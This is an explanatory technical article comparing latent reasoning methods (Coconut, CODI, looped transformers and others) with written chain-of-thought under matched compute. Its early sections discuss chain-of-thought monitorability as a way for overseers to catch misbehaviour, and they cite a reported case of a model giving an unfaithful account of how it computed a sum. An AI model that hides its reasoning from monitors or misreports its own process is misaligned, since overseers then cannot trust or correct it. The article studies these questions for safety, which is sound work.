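# Latent reasoning and written chain-of-thought compared at equal compute

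## What are written and latent reasoning, and why compare them at equal compute?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. It usually answers multi-step questions better if it writes out the steps first. Researchers call these written steps a chain-of-thought, or CoT. Since about 2023, they have also trained models to use latent reasoning, in which the model passes vectors of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing the steps out, and the first text it produces is the answer.

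Latent reasoning could be more efficient than written reasoning, because a vector can hold more than a word and many of the words in a chain-of-thought are only there to make it read as English. But people can read a written chain-of-thought and use it to catch a model misbehaving, so it matters for safety which kind of reasoning works better. This is hard to establish because the two kinds of model often do very different amounts of computation before they answer.

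### From tokens to hidden states and back

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes them. The model looks up a vector for each token and sends these vectors through the layers. In each layer, attention gathers information for each position in the text from that position and earlier ones, and a small network transforms each position's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector already there. The vector at any position and layer is called a hidden state.

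After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks one token. This full run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the text and runs another forward pass.

Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat this number as constant regardless of input length, so a harder question does not get more layers. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A model with 12 layers will therefore run out of layers on a chain of 30 such steps unless there is some way to compute them in parallel.

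Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that a single layer was enough to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. But without written steps, their transformers needed many layers to compose a long list of permutations or square a number repeatedly, or failed outright.

Writing a step down gets around the limit. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later positions, but never back down. Layer 3 can't use what layer 12 computed at the previous position, because it only receives what the layers below it produced. But the model produces a written token at the top layer and reads it back in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this is the only downward route in a standard transformer, and they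 compare the text to working memory. In the 12-layer model, writing ten tokens adds up to 120 layers of serial computation before the answer. Li and colleagues prove formally that the depth of the network caps the number of serial operations when there are no intermediate tokens, and that T tokens raise the cap to T.

Latent reasoning can use the same loop. In the version that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced, the only change is in what goes back in at the bottom. Write h for the last hidden state, W for the matrix that scores the vocabulary, and e(x) for the vector the model looks up for token x. Then:

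- Written step: compute softmax(Wh), pick one token x, and use e(x) as the next input.
- Latent step: use h itself as the next input.

(Other designs repeat the layers at a single position instead.) Both loops add depth, so depth alone is no reason to prefer either. Any advantage must come from the information carried from one pass to the next.

### What a token loses and what it keeps

A hidden state can hold far more information than a written token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits, enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of some 33,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many. These storage sizes set a ceiling on what a hidden state could carry, but they don't measure how much of that capacity a model uses.

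Suppose the model gives one next step a probability of 40% and another 35%. If it writes the first, the text doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of fine-grained uncertainty among the things a model drops when it turns a hidden state into words, along with partial results that can't be neatly put into words. Not all of this information is lost, because later positions can still use attention to access the hidden states behind an earlier token. But information from near the top of the layer stack is then available only near the top, so few layers remain to process it.

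Written tokens have two advantages over hidden states. The first is that they are exact. Once a model has written "96", the next pass starts from the same vector it would get for any other 96. If a hidden state is slightly off, the error remains when the model feeds it back, and small errors may build up over several steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with written reasoning stronger where a model must keep exact symbols and latent reasoning stronger where it must explore. The second advantage is that written tokens leave a record people can read. Nothing guarantees that people can follow the steps in it, but Korbak and colleagues argue that by default they can, because models learn from human text and tend to use words the way humans do.

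### Three benchmarks

The relevant tests are compositional tasks, whose answers depend on combining several intermediate results in the right order. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a fixed number of layers limits transformers most on these tasks. Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in these comparisons.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The answer is a number, so a model can almost never guess it. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the answer, its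 accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the solution first. Large models have long scored much higher, but latent reasoning researchers still use the benchmark because they often work with small models, for which it remains hard.

ProntoQA tests deduction. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generate each item with a program that builds a small hierarchy of categories, picks a starting point, and moves up the hierarchy one rule at a time. For example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, and carnivores are not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. Most versions replace the real categories with invented words such as "wumpus" so that a model can't use what it already knows about animals. The program also adds distracting statements to block shortcuts. Saparov and He found that the GPT-3 models of the time were good at single deductions but poor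 at planning. When several valid steps were available, the models sometimes chose the wrong one, which often left the proof incomplete and the answer wrong.

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to test that weakness. The statements still have the form "every X is a Y", but together they form a branching graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links. The shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 steps. Each question offers two options, only one of which the named individual can reach, so random guessing scores 50% on average.

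One of their examples asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. It gives 23 statements, of which 13 concern other individuals or categories that Tom never reaches. The remaining ten boil down to this, reading each arrow as "is a":

- Tom → terpus, dumpus
- terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus
- gerpus → brimpus, lorpus
- fompus → yerpus
- brimpus → lempus

Tom is a dumpus and a terpus. Nothing follows from being a dumpus, so the only way forward is through terpus, which has four options. Lorpus leads nowhere, and fompus leads to yerpus and stops. Brimpus leads directly to lempus, and gerpus gets there one step later. So Tom is a lempus, by the route Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus. Tom can't reach scrompus, because the only way there is through rorpus, and the only ways to rorpus are through shumpus and rempus, neither of which he can reach.

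All four continuations from terpus are true, so a solver has to look further ahead to tell which are good. A model that writes "every terpus is a fompus" has written something correct that leads to a dead end. It can then back up, or it can invent a link that the problem doesn't contain, as Hao and colleagues often saw their written-reasoning model do. A hidden state might in principle hold all four options for another step and drop the bad ones later. This possibility explains much of the interest in ProsQA.

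Working backwards is also an easier way to solve this item. Only a brimpus is a lempus, only a terpus or a gerpus is a brimpus, and Tom is a terpus. The backward search branches less than the forward one, so a model could get the right answer without tracking many forward paths at once.

### The budget before the answer

The planning budget is the computation a model does between reading the question and starting its answer. Comparisons need to control for it because extra computation improves performance by itself. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states matter more than the written text, but it also concludes from the published evidence that serial computation drives performance. If a latent reasoner beats a model that answers at once, its advantage may come from the content of its vectors or just from having six more passes.

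In comparisons with written reasoning, the latent model is the one that uses fewer forward passes. On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues' written-reasoning model generated an average of 49.4 tokens per problem, while their latent model used 14.2, counting each fed-back vector as a token. The answer alone takes about 8 tokens, leaving roughly 41 passes for reasoning in the written model and 6 in the latent model. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures are about 23 and 6. Extra passes can't explain the latent model's higher score on ProsQA, since it had far fewer, but they might explain the written model's higher score on GSM8K.

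Counting passes is only one way to measure compute, and even passes are hard to match between methods. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) notes that a model writing a chain-of-thought chooses its own length, while earlier latent methods mostly fix the number of steps during training. The performance question is which way of reasoning gets more answers right for a given planning budget.

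### What an observer can learn

The other question is how much an observer can learn from the process. Three properties matter here, and people often confuse them.

**Decodability** is how well an intermediate result can be recovered from a hidden state. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes finding the intermediate result "Texas" inside Claude when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

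**Faithfulness** is how closely a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but Anthropic's researchers found that one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

**Monitorability** is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or other signals. One test in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) checks whether a monitor can tell that a model relied on a hint.

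A model can have one of these properties without the others. The account of carrying the one is unfaithful, but that wouldn't make it harder for a monitor to detect cheating. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness for a similar reason. A value can also be decodable from a hidden state without affecting anything. In the Dallas case, the researchers tested whether the internal "Texas" affected the answer by replacing it with "California", and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

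These properties also matter when comparing accuracy. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish multi-step computation from a shortcut. A model that answers "lempus" may have followed the path from Tom, worked backwards from the options, or guessed. If it wrote its steps, anyone can check each line against the 23 statements, though the model may have reached the answer some other way. If it used six hidden vectors, an observer needs a method for reading them, and then an experiment like the Texas swap to show that their contents affected the answer.

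## How do models reason in hidden vectors?

Training a model to write out its reasoning is easy because the training data contains the words it should write. Nobody knows which hidden vectors a model should produce, so every latent method has to get its training signal from somewhere else. The methods differ mainly in where they get that signal, but also in what the model carries from one step to the next and in what makes it stop.

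*Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into two groups. Horizontal methods add positions after the question, each holding a vector in place of a written token. Vertical methods instead rerun layers at the existing positions. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced, is the best-known horizontal method, and many later methods modify it.

### Coconut: removing the written steps in stages

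A Coconut model first reads the question and then a marker that opens the latent stretch. If the marker is at position i, the inputs up to position t are:

e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁

Hao and colleagues call each fed-back hidden state h a continuous thought. A second marker ends the sequence of continuous thoughts, and the model goes back to reading and writing tokens. The thoughts stay in the context, so the model can attend to all of them as it writes the answer.

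Training starts with ordinary written reasoning and replaces it with continuous thoughts one step at a time. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps. Hao and colleagues set c to 2 for GSM8K.

One GSM8K problem concerns John, who cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month, each cut costs $100, and the question is what he pays per year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 / 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 / 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 100 × 3 = 300 dollars. The model sees this problem in five forms:

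- Stage 0: question, steps 1 to 4, answer.
- Stage 1: question, 2 thoughts, steps 2 to 4, answer.
- Stage 2: question, 4 thoughts, steps 3 and 4, answer.
- Stage 3: question, 6 thoughts, step 4, answer.
- Final stage: question, 6 thoughts, answer.

The final stage removes any remaining written steps without adding thoughts, because few problems have more than three steps. John's problem has four, so its six thoughts have to replace all four.

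The loss covers only the text that comes after the thoughts. In stage 1, it penalizes the model for predicting "2 / 0.5 = 4" badly, and the gradient flows back from that text into the two thoughts before it. The thoughts only have to help predict what follows, so they might contain something quite different from the missing step, "4 − 2 = 2". Hao and colleagues see this as a strength, since the model may find a better representation than the sentence it replaces.

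Training in stages was essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped the earlier stages and trained a model only on the final form, it did no better than one that answered directly. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when the model should stop thinking, but a constant number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that instead.

Coconut is slow to train. With written reasoning, the whole text exists in advance, so the model can process every position in one forward pass and learn to predict each token from the real ones before it (teacher forcing). With continuous thoughts, the model feeds each thought back in as the next input, so it has to compute them in order. Training with n thoughts takes n + 1 sequential passes, one to produce each thought and one to score the remaining text. The final GSM8K stage uses six thoughts, so it takes seven passes. Storing earlier results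 avoids repeating work, but each pass still has to wait for the one before.

### CODI: copying the effect of written reasoning

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that models forget part of what they have learned as Coconut moves from stage to stage. *CODI* keeps Coconut's feedback loop, adding a small network that transforms each hidden state before it goes back in, but replaces the stages with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both a teacher and the student that learns to imitate it. As the teacher, the model reads the question and the written steps and learns to predict the text in the usual way. As the student, it is given the question without the written steps, produces six continuous thoughts, and learns to give the answer.

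The two meet at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's hidden state has drawn on all the written steps through attention. CODI pulls the student's hidden state at the colon towards the teacher's in each of the model's M layers:

L_KD = (1/M) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

This term changes only the student's side, so the teacher's hidden state doesn't drift towards the student's. The full loss is a weighted sum of this term, the teacher's loss on the written solution, and the student's loss on the answer.

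Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's text, which in John's problem is 100 × 3 = 300. If that step stayed in, the teacher's hidden state at the colon might be little more than a copy of "300", and the student would learn nothing about how to reach the answer.

A full set of hidden states is a much more informative training target than a number, but it applies at only one position, after the thinking is over. The student still has to learn what to put in each of the six thoughts without a direct target for any of them.

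### SIM-CoT and MUX: a target for every thought

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that Coconut's training sometimes collapsed when they raised the number of latent thoughts to five. In the failed models, the thoughts became nearly identical. When Wei and colleagues converted them into tokens, they got mostly numbers and almost no plus or minus signs.

SIM-CoT adds a second language model, a decoder, during training. The decoder receives the k-th thought, zₖ, and has to write out the k-th step:

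L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₖ,ₜ is token t of step k, and the last term stands for the tokens before it in the same step. The decoder receives neither the question nor the other thoughts, so z₁ has to contain enough information to produce "4 − 2 = 2". When it doesn't, the error propagates back through the decoder into the main model. The main model also learns to give the answer, as before. SIM-CoT discards the decoder after training, so it adds no computation at test time, and it can be added to either Coconut or CODI. It puts each step into a thought, but the model may not use that thought, because the answer can also attend directly to the question.

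Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, get a target for each thought without a second language model. They take the tokens of one written step and blend them into a single distribution over the vocabulary, giving each position a different weight:

mux(r) = Σⱼ αⱼ · onehot(rⱼ)

Here onehot(rⱼ) is a vector with a 1 for the j-th token of the step and 0 everywhere else, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. The model's output matrix turns each thought into a distribution over the vocabulary, and the loss measures how far that distribution is from the blend. The vocabulary is used only in the loss, and the model still takes the hidden state as its input.

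The weights have to differ because a blend doesn't otherwise record order. With equal weights, "4 − 2 = 2" and "2 − 2 = 4" give the same blend. Suppose instead that each symbol is one token and each weight is half the one before. The blend for "4 − 2 = 2" is then about 52% "4", 26% "−", 16% "2" and 6% "=". Only the third and fifth weights add up to 16%, so the 2s must be in those positions, and the rest of the step can be worked out the same way. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this works for any weights whose subsets all have different sums.

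They call such a target lossless, but a trained model only approximates it. If each token's weight is half the previous one's, the twentieth token of a step gets about a millionth of the total, which a model could hardly reproduce. Weights that fall more slowly would ease this problem.

### PLaT: separating the planner from the writer

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLaT, which keeps its decoder after training. One model, the Planner, reads the question and produces a series of vectors, each computed from the question and the previous vectors. A separate Decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The Planner never receives this text, so the Decoder's output doesn't affect the reasoning.

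PLaT's loss resembles SIM-CoT's in that the Decoder has to reconstruct each piece of the written solution from the matching vector. But in PLaT the answer is the last piece of text, and the Decoder writes it without seeing the question, so the answer has to pass through a latent vector. In Coconut and CODI, it could come straight from the question. The Planner still doesn't have to work step by step, since it sees the question throughout and could compute the answer in the last vector.

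PLaT also has no fixed number of vectors. It stops when the decoded text contains "The answer is:" followed by a complete answer, so longer problems can take more vectors. The Decoder's work counts towards PLaT's compute. On 200 GSM8K questions with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 12.8 forward passes for PLaT, 6 for Coconut and 25.6 for written reasoning.

### Soft Thinking: blending tokens without training

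All of the methods above learn from worked solutions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, instead took existing reasoning models and changed only what they read back. In place of one chosen token, the next input is an average of all the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up), weighted by the probabilities p that the model has just computed:

ẽ = Σₖ pₖ e(k)

If one token has a probability of 40% and another 35%, the next input is 0.40 times the first token's embedding plus 0.35 times the second's, plus small amounts of others. In practice, Zhang and colleagues drop the unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. When one token has a probability of 100%, the average is that token's embedding, and the step is the same as a written one.

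A model can use these inputs without further training because, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains, an average of token embeddings always lies among embeddings the model already uses. A raw hidden state may lie outside that region. Zhang and colleagues point out that models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have separate matrices for input and output tokens, so their hidden states and input embeddings lie in different spaces.

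The blends are still unfamiliar to the model, and a long run of them can make it repeat itself. A rule called Cold Stop limits this. At each step it computes the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is low when the model is confident. If entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, the thinking ends. It also ends if the most likely token is the marker that closes the reasoning. The resulting number of steps is close to the number of tokens in written reasoning. On four maths and science benchmarks, QwQ-32B averaged 5,719 steps with Soft Thinking and 6,472 tokens with ordinary sampling.

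Zhang and colleagues argue that a blend lets the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. The true probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every possible next token t, Σ p(t | x) p(y | x, t). Soft Thinking replaces this sum with a single evaluation at the average token. The two would be equal if the model responded linearly to its input, but a transformer doesn't. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models mostly follow the most probable token in a blend and largely ignore the others. To counter this, it adds randomness to the blend's weights so that the most probable token doesn't always get the largest weight. *SofT-GRPO* goes further by training models on soft tokens with reinforcement learning.

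### PCCoT and KaVa: refining a block of thoughts together

Wu, Teng and Tu (2025), in *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration*, tackled the slow training. Their method, PCCoT, uses Jacobi iteration, a standard way of solving linked equations: guess all the unknowns, then repeatedly update every one of them from the previous round's guesses. PCCoT starts with 24 placeholder vectors after the question and runs all of them through the model at once. Before each further pass, it replaces the input at every placeholder with the previous pass's output from one position earlier:

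inputᵢ (pass t + 1) = hᵢ₋₁ (pass t)

Wu and colleagues use three of these extra passes, four in total. The first thought depends only on the question, so after one extra pass it matches what Coconut's loop would have produced. The second matches after two extra passes, and the third after three. The other 21 thoughts still depend on unfinished guesses, but with enough passes all 24 would match.

Wu and colleagues found that the thoughts in trained PCCoT models don't converge as the passes continue. The model seems to have learned a computation suited to a few passes, rather than a quick approximation to sequential thinking.

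Without extra passes, the placeholders never receive a hidden state, so they are pause tokens, which give the model more positions to compute in but no more depth. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut against a pause-as-thought control, which goes through all of Coconut's stages with fixed learned placeholders instead of fed-back hidden states. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from the feedback.

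PCCoT uses CODI's training losses. Training GPT-2 on GSM8K problems took 13.7 hours with PCCoT, 24.9 hours with 12 sequential thoughts and 11.9 hours with pause tokens, so PCCoT avoided most of the extra time that sequential thoughts add. Ordinary training on written solutions took 4.4 hours, and Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to distillation. PCCoT reduces waiting but not the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Running 24 positions through the model four times takes roughly four times the arithmetic of producing 24 thoughts one by one.

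*KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) keeps PCCoT's 24 thoughts and three iterations but gives the thoughts a more detailed target. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention units, called heads. For every position, each head stores a key, which later positions use to compute how much to attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Later positions can get information from a written step only through these keys and values, so KaVa trains the thoughts to reproduce them.

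A written solution usually has more than 24 tokens, so KaVa first shortens the teacher's record. Each head keeps 24 positions, chosen by a score that combines how strongly the answer attends to a position with how much its key resembles the others. The added loss is the distance between the teacher's remaining keys and values and the student's:

L_KV = (1/2M) (‖K_teacher − K_student‖ + ‖V_teacher − V_student‖)

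M is now the number of thoughts, and the norms are either absolute or squared differences. KaVa adds this term to CODI's losses, so the student gets guidance at all 24 positions as well as at the colon. Because each head makes its own selection, one thought may have to match material from many different words. Unlike SIM-CoT's thoughts, KaVa's are not each paired with a sentence or equation.

Parallel passes also make it practical to add feedback to models that still write ordinary text. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), the input at each position is the usual token embedding plus a transformed hidden state from the previous position. Two training passes were enough, and a third made almost no difference. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) uses six passes for a similar design and sends gradients through only the last two. Its models trained with few passes worked well when run with the same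 number, but got worse as additional passes brought the computation closer to the exact sequential result, which is what a model computes when it generates text.

### LaDiR and FLaRe: thinking by removing noise

Another family of methods uses a variational autoencoder to give the vectors a meaning before any model reasons with them. An encoder network compresses a written solution into a few vectors, called a code, and a decoder network turns the code back into text. The reasoning model is then trained with these codes as its targets. At test time there is no written solution to encode, so the model must generate a code from the question alone.

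FLaRe, the method in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, does this by starting from random noise. In training, it mixes noise ε with the correct code z:

zₜ = (1 − t) ε + t z

The model receives the question, the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the code. To answer a new question, it starts from pure noise and takes 20 small steps in the directions it predicts, updating all eight vectors of the code each time. The same model then generates the answer from the finished code. Taking more steps uses more computation, and a different noise sample can lead to a different line of reasoning, whereas Coconut produces the same thoughts for a question every time.

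*LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a block of vectors for each sentence of the solution. Each vector can attend to the others in its block and to earlier blocks, but not to later ones. After each block, the model predicts whether to open another or start the answer, so the amount of compute it uses depends on the problem.

In both methods, a model that learns to answer only from perfect codes will be unprepared for its own imperfect ones. Kang and colleagues therefore add a second training stage in which the model generates its own blocks and the answer loss is backpropagated through them. FLaRe also trains the model on its own thoughts. It later trains on new questions too, keeping the thoughts that decode to a correct answer.

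A more exact code can lower accuracy. When FLaRe's code was expanded from 8 vectors to 32, the decoder reproduced 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The model has to generate every extra detail in the code correctly from the question.

### Looped transformers: repeating layers

Vertical methods need no thoughts in the sequence. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, study the simplest version. A block f of k layers processes the whole input, and its output goes through the same block again:

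H⁽ʳ⁾ = f(H⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, …, L

H⁽⁰⁾ contains the embeddings of the input, and the model computes its prediction from H⁽ᴸ⁾. Looping k layers L times gives the model the depth and FLOPs of a network with k × L layers but the parameters of one with k. For example, a single layer looped 12 times uses as many FLOPs as a 12-layer model but stores a twelfth of the weights.

Training a looped model doesn't require written reasoning steps. Saunshi and colleagues taught small looped models to add lists of three-digit numbers using only the problems and their answers, and they trained larger ones on ordinary text. The designer usually sets the number of loops, L, but Chen and colleagues describe versions in which a small routing network chooses it for each token.

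Looping and adding positions can provide the same depth with very different amounts of compute. For a 100-token question, six continuous thoughts send six more positions through the model, while six more loops of the whole stack send all 100 positions through six more times, or 600 in total. Each loop can advance the computation at every position, whereas Coconut computes one new vector per pass. Saunshi and colleagues describe written reasoning similarly, as a looped model that produces only one new token per loop. But looping adds no positions, so intermediate results have to fit into those the question already occupies.

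Some recent designs loop over added latent positions. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) loops a shared block over a fixed set of these positions and takes its training targets from an autoencoder, as LaDiR does. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) trains its positions against the written steps.

| Method | What the next step receives | What supervises the thinking | What sets the budget |
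|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Last hidden state | Remaining text, in stages | Fixed number of thoughts |
| CODI | Transformed hidden state | Answer; teacher's state at the colon | Fixed number of thoughts |
| SIM-CoT | Last hidden state | Answer; text of each step | Fixed number of thoughts |
| MUX | Last hidden state | Answer; weighted blend of each step's tokens | Fixed number of thoughts |
| PLaT | Planner's transformed hidden state | Text of each segment, including the answer | Decoded text reaches an answer |
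| Soft Thinking | Weighted average of token embeddings | No added training | Model's confidence or its end marker |
| PCCoT | Previous pass's hidden states | Same as CODI | Fixed thoughts and passes |
| KaVa | Previous pass's hidden states | CODI's losses; teacher's keys and values | Fixed thoughts and passes |
| FLaRe | Partly denoised code | Code of the written solution; answer | Fixed vectors and denoising steps |
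| LaDiR | Partly denoised block; earlier blocks | Code of each sentence; answer | Model chooses the number of blocks |
| Looped transformer | Hidden states at all positions | Answer or ordinary text | Number of loops |

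## What must be held equal in a fair comparison?

Latent methods use computation in such different ways that two of them can match on one measure of compute and differ widely on another. "Equal compute" therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

### What "equal compute" can mean

The easiest measure is the number of positions, either tokens or latent vectors, that a model generates between the question and the answer. This count shows how much of the context the reasoning takes up, but it is a poor measure of compute because a written token goes through the layers once, while a latent position may go through them many times.

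Sequential steps are the forward passes that have to run one after another. Their number limits how long a chain of dependent operations the model can carry out, and largely determines how long a person waits when nobody else is using the machine.

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a method does, and therefore how much hardware time it uses if the hardware is always busy. The usual estimate is two FLOPs per parameter per position because, as *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

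Users notice waiting time, but it depends on the chip, the software and which part of the response is timed. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* reports that on coding problems, the reasoning phase took 0.06 seconds for its looped model, LLoCoT, and 2.47 seconds for written reasoning. The relative gap was much smaller for the whole response, at 11.47 seconds against 15.16, because both models spent most of their time writing the answer, which was a program. The original model, which did no separate reasoning, was the slowest at 22.59 seconds because it wrote the longest answers.

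Memory determines whether a model fits on a device and how many users can share it. Memory holds the weights and the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions. LLoCoT's peak memory use was 6.3 GiB, against 3.3 GiB for written reasoning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) expresses memory use as speed by finding the largest batch of sequences that fits and measuring how many tokens per second the GPU produces at that size.

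Parameter count needs to be considered separately from compute because looped models reuse weights. Someone building a model for a phone may need the best one that fits in a fixed amount of storage, while a data centre can run a larger one instead. In *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), a looped model with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 48% on two maths benchmarks, and an ordinary model with 4 billion averaged 83%. The larger model took only 1.4 times as long per token but needed about five times the memory.

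Training compute and data should be held equal because a latent model may score higher simply because it trained for longer. LOTUS, the looped model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, starts from a model that has already learned to write its steps and then trains for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data). According to the developers' model card, that starting model is also the written-reasoning baseline. Extra training can also improve a model that isn't looped. When Sukthanker and Cameron tripled the fine-tuning data for an unlooped 0.8B model, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%.

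### A worked count (author's own calculation)

LOTUS puts six blocks of 25 latent positions after the question and refines all 150 together in six sequential passes. Its 3-billion-parameter version can be compared with a model of the same size that writes about 28 tokens of equations. At two FLOPs per parameter, each position takes 6 billion FLOPs per pass.

- Written: 28 × 6 billion = 168 billion FLOPs, in 28 sequential passes.
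- Latent: 150 × 6 × 6 billion = 5.4 trillion FLOPs, in 6 sequential passes.

The latent model does about 32 times as much arithmetic in about a fifth of the sequential steps, and it finishes its reasoning sooner.

| Measure | Written model | LOTUS | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions generated | 28 | 150 | How much context does the reasoning take up? |
| Sequential steps | 28 | 6 | How long a chain of dependent operations can the model run? |
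| FLOPs | 0.17 trillion | 5.4 trillion | What does the reasoning cost on fully used hardware? |
| Waiting time, one user | 339 ms | 133 ms | How long does a person wait for the reasoning? |
| Memory for the reasoning | 28 cached positions | 150 cached positions | How many users fit on one device? |
| Parameters | 3 billion | 3 billion | How large a model must the device store? |
| Training | Written solutions | The same, then 30 more epochs | Is the method better, or only trained for longer? |

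The 28 tokens are an estimate, since the LOTUS paper doesn't report the length of the written solutions. Two rough checks give slightly lower numbers. CODI's six sequential thoughts took 88 ms on the same model, or about 15 ms per pass, and at that rate 339 ms is enough for about 23 tokens. Kuzina and colleagues counted 31.6 passes for the steps and the answer in one of their written-reasoning models, trained on the same kind of equations. The answer takes six or seven of those passes, which leaves about 25 for the steps.

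The pass count is also uncertain. The paper describes six iterations, but its formula adds an initial pass before them, which makes seven. The timings fit seven slightly better. With only six latent positions, the reasoning took 111 ms, or seven passes of about 16 ms each. With 23 tokens and seven passes, the ratio would be 46 rather than 32.

These ratios cover only the reasoning. Both models also read the question and write the answer, and LOTUS reads the question only once. With a 60-token question and a 7-token answer, LOTUS would do about ten times as much arithmetic as the other model over the whole problem.

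### Why more arithmetic can take less time

*Think-at-Hard* (2025) describes two stages in running a language model. The model first processes the whole question in parallel (prefill), then processes one new token at a time (decode).

Decoding uses hardware inefficiently because the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory for every pass, and for a single token it does only two operations with each weight. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* gives the example of an ordinary CPU with weights stored in half a byte each. Decoding then takes four operations per byte, but the CPU could do 20 in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for weights. Engineers call such work memory-bound and the number of operations per byte its arithmetic intensity.

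A pass over 150 positions uses each fetched weight 150 times, so much of the extra arithmetic fits into time the processor would otherwise spend waiting. Widening the LOTUS latent block from 6 positions to 300 increased the arithmetic in the loop 50-fold but made the reasoning only 30 ms longer.

This only works if the positions go through the layers together. Many looped language models instead run their layers several times in sequence for each token, and every repeat delays the token further. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* found that, with a single sequence, two loops made a decoding step take 2.3 times as long as an ordinary model's, three loops 3.4 times and five loops 5.7 times.

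Some newer designs rearrange the work so that a GPU can run different loops at the same time. *InfuseLoop* (2026) found that extra loops then increased latency only modestly. But *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out that this doesn't reduce the computation, and the model still has to run every loop during training.

A server handling many users at once can process their questions as a batch, fetching each weight once for all of them, so the spare arithmetic that LOTUS relies on goes to other users. This could matter quickly, according to a rough estimate (again the author's own). A top data-centre GPU can do about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory. With 16-bit weights, each position needs about one operation per byte, so a pass should take about the same time for any number of positions up to about 300.

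Two simultaneous LOTUS questions reach that limit, while the written model would need 300. Beyond two, LOTUS's passes get longer in proportion to the number of questions. At about nine questions, its six long passes would take as long as the written model's 28 short ones, and with more the written model would finish first. Real systems reach neither peak arithmetic speed nor peak memory speed, so the actual crossover could be well above or below nine. Still, a speed advantage measured with one user may disappear on a busy server.

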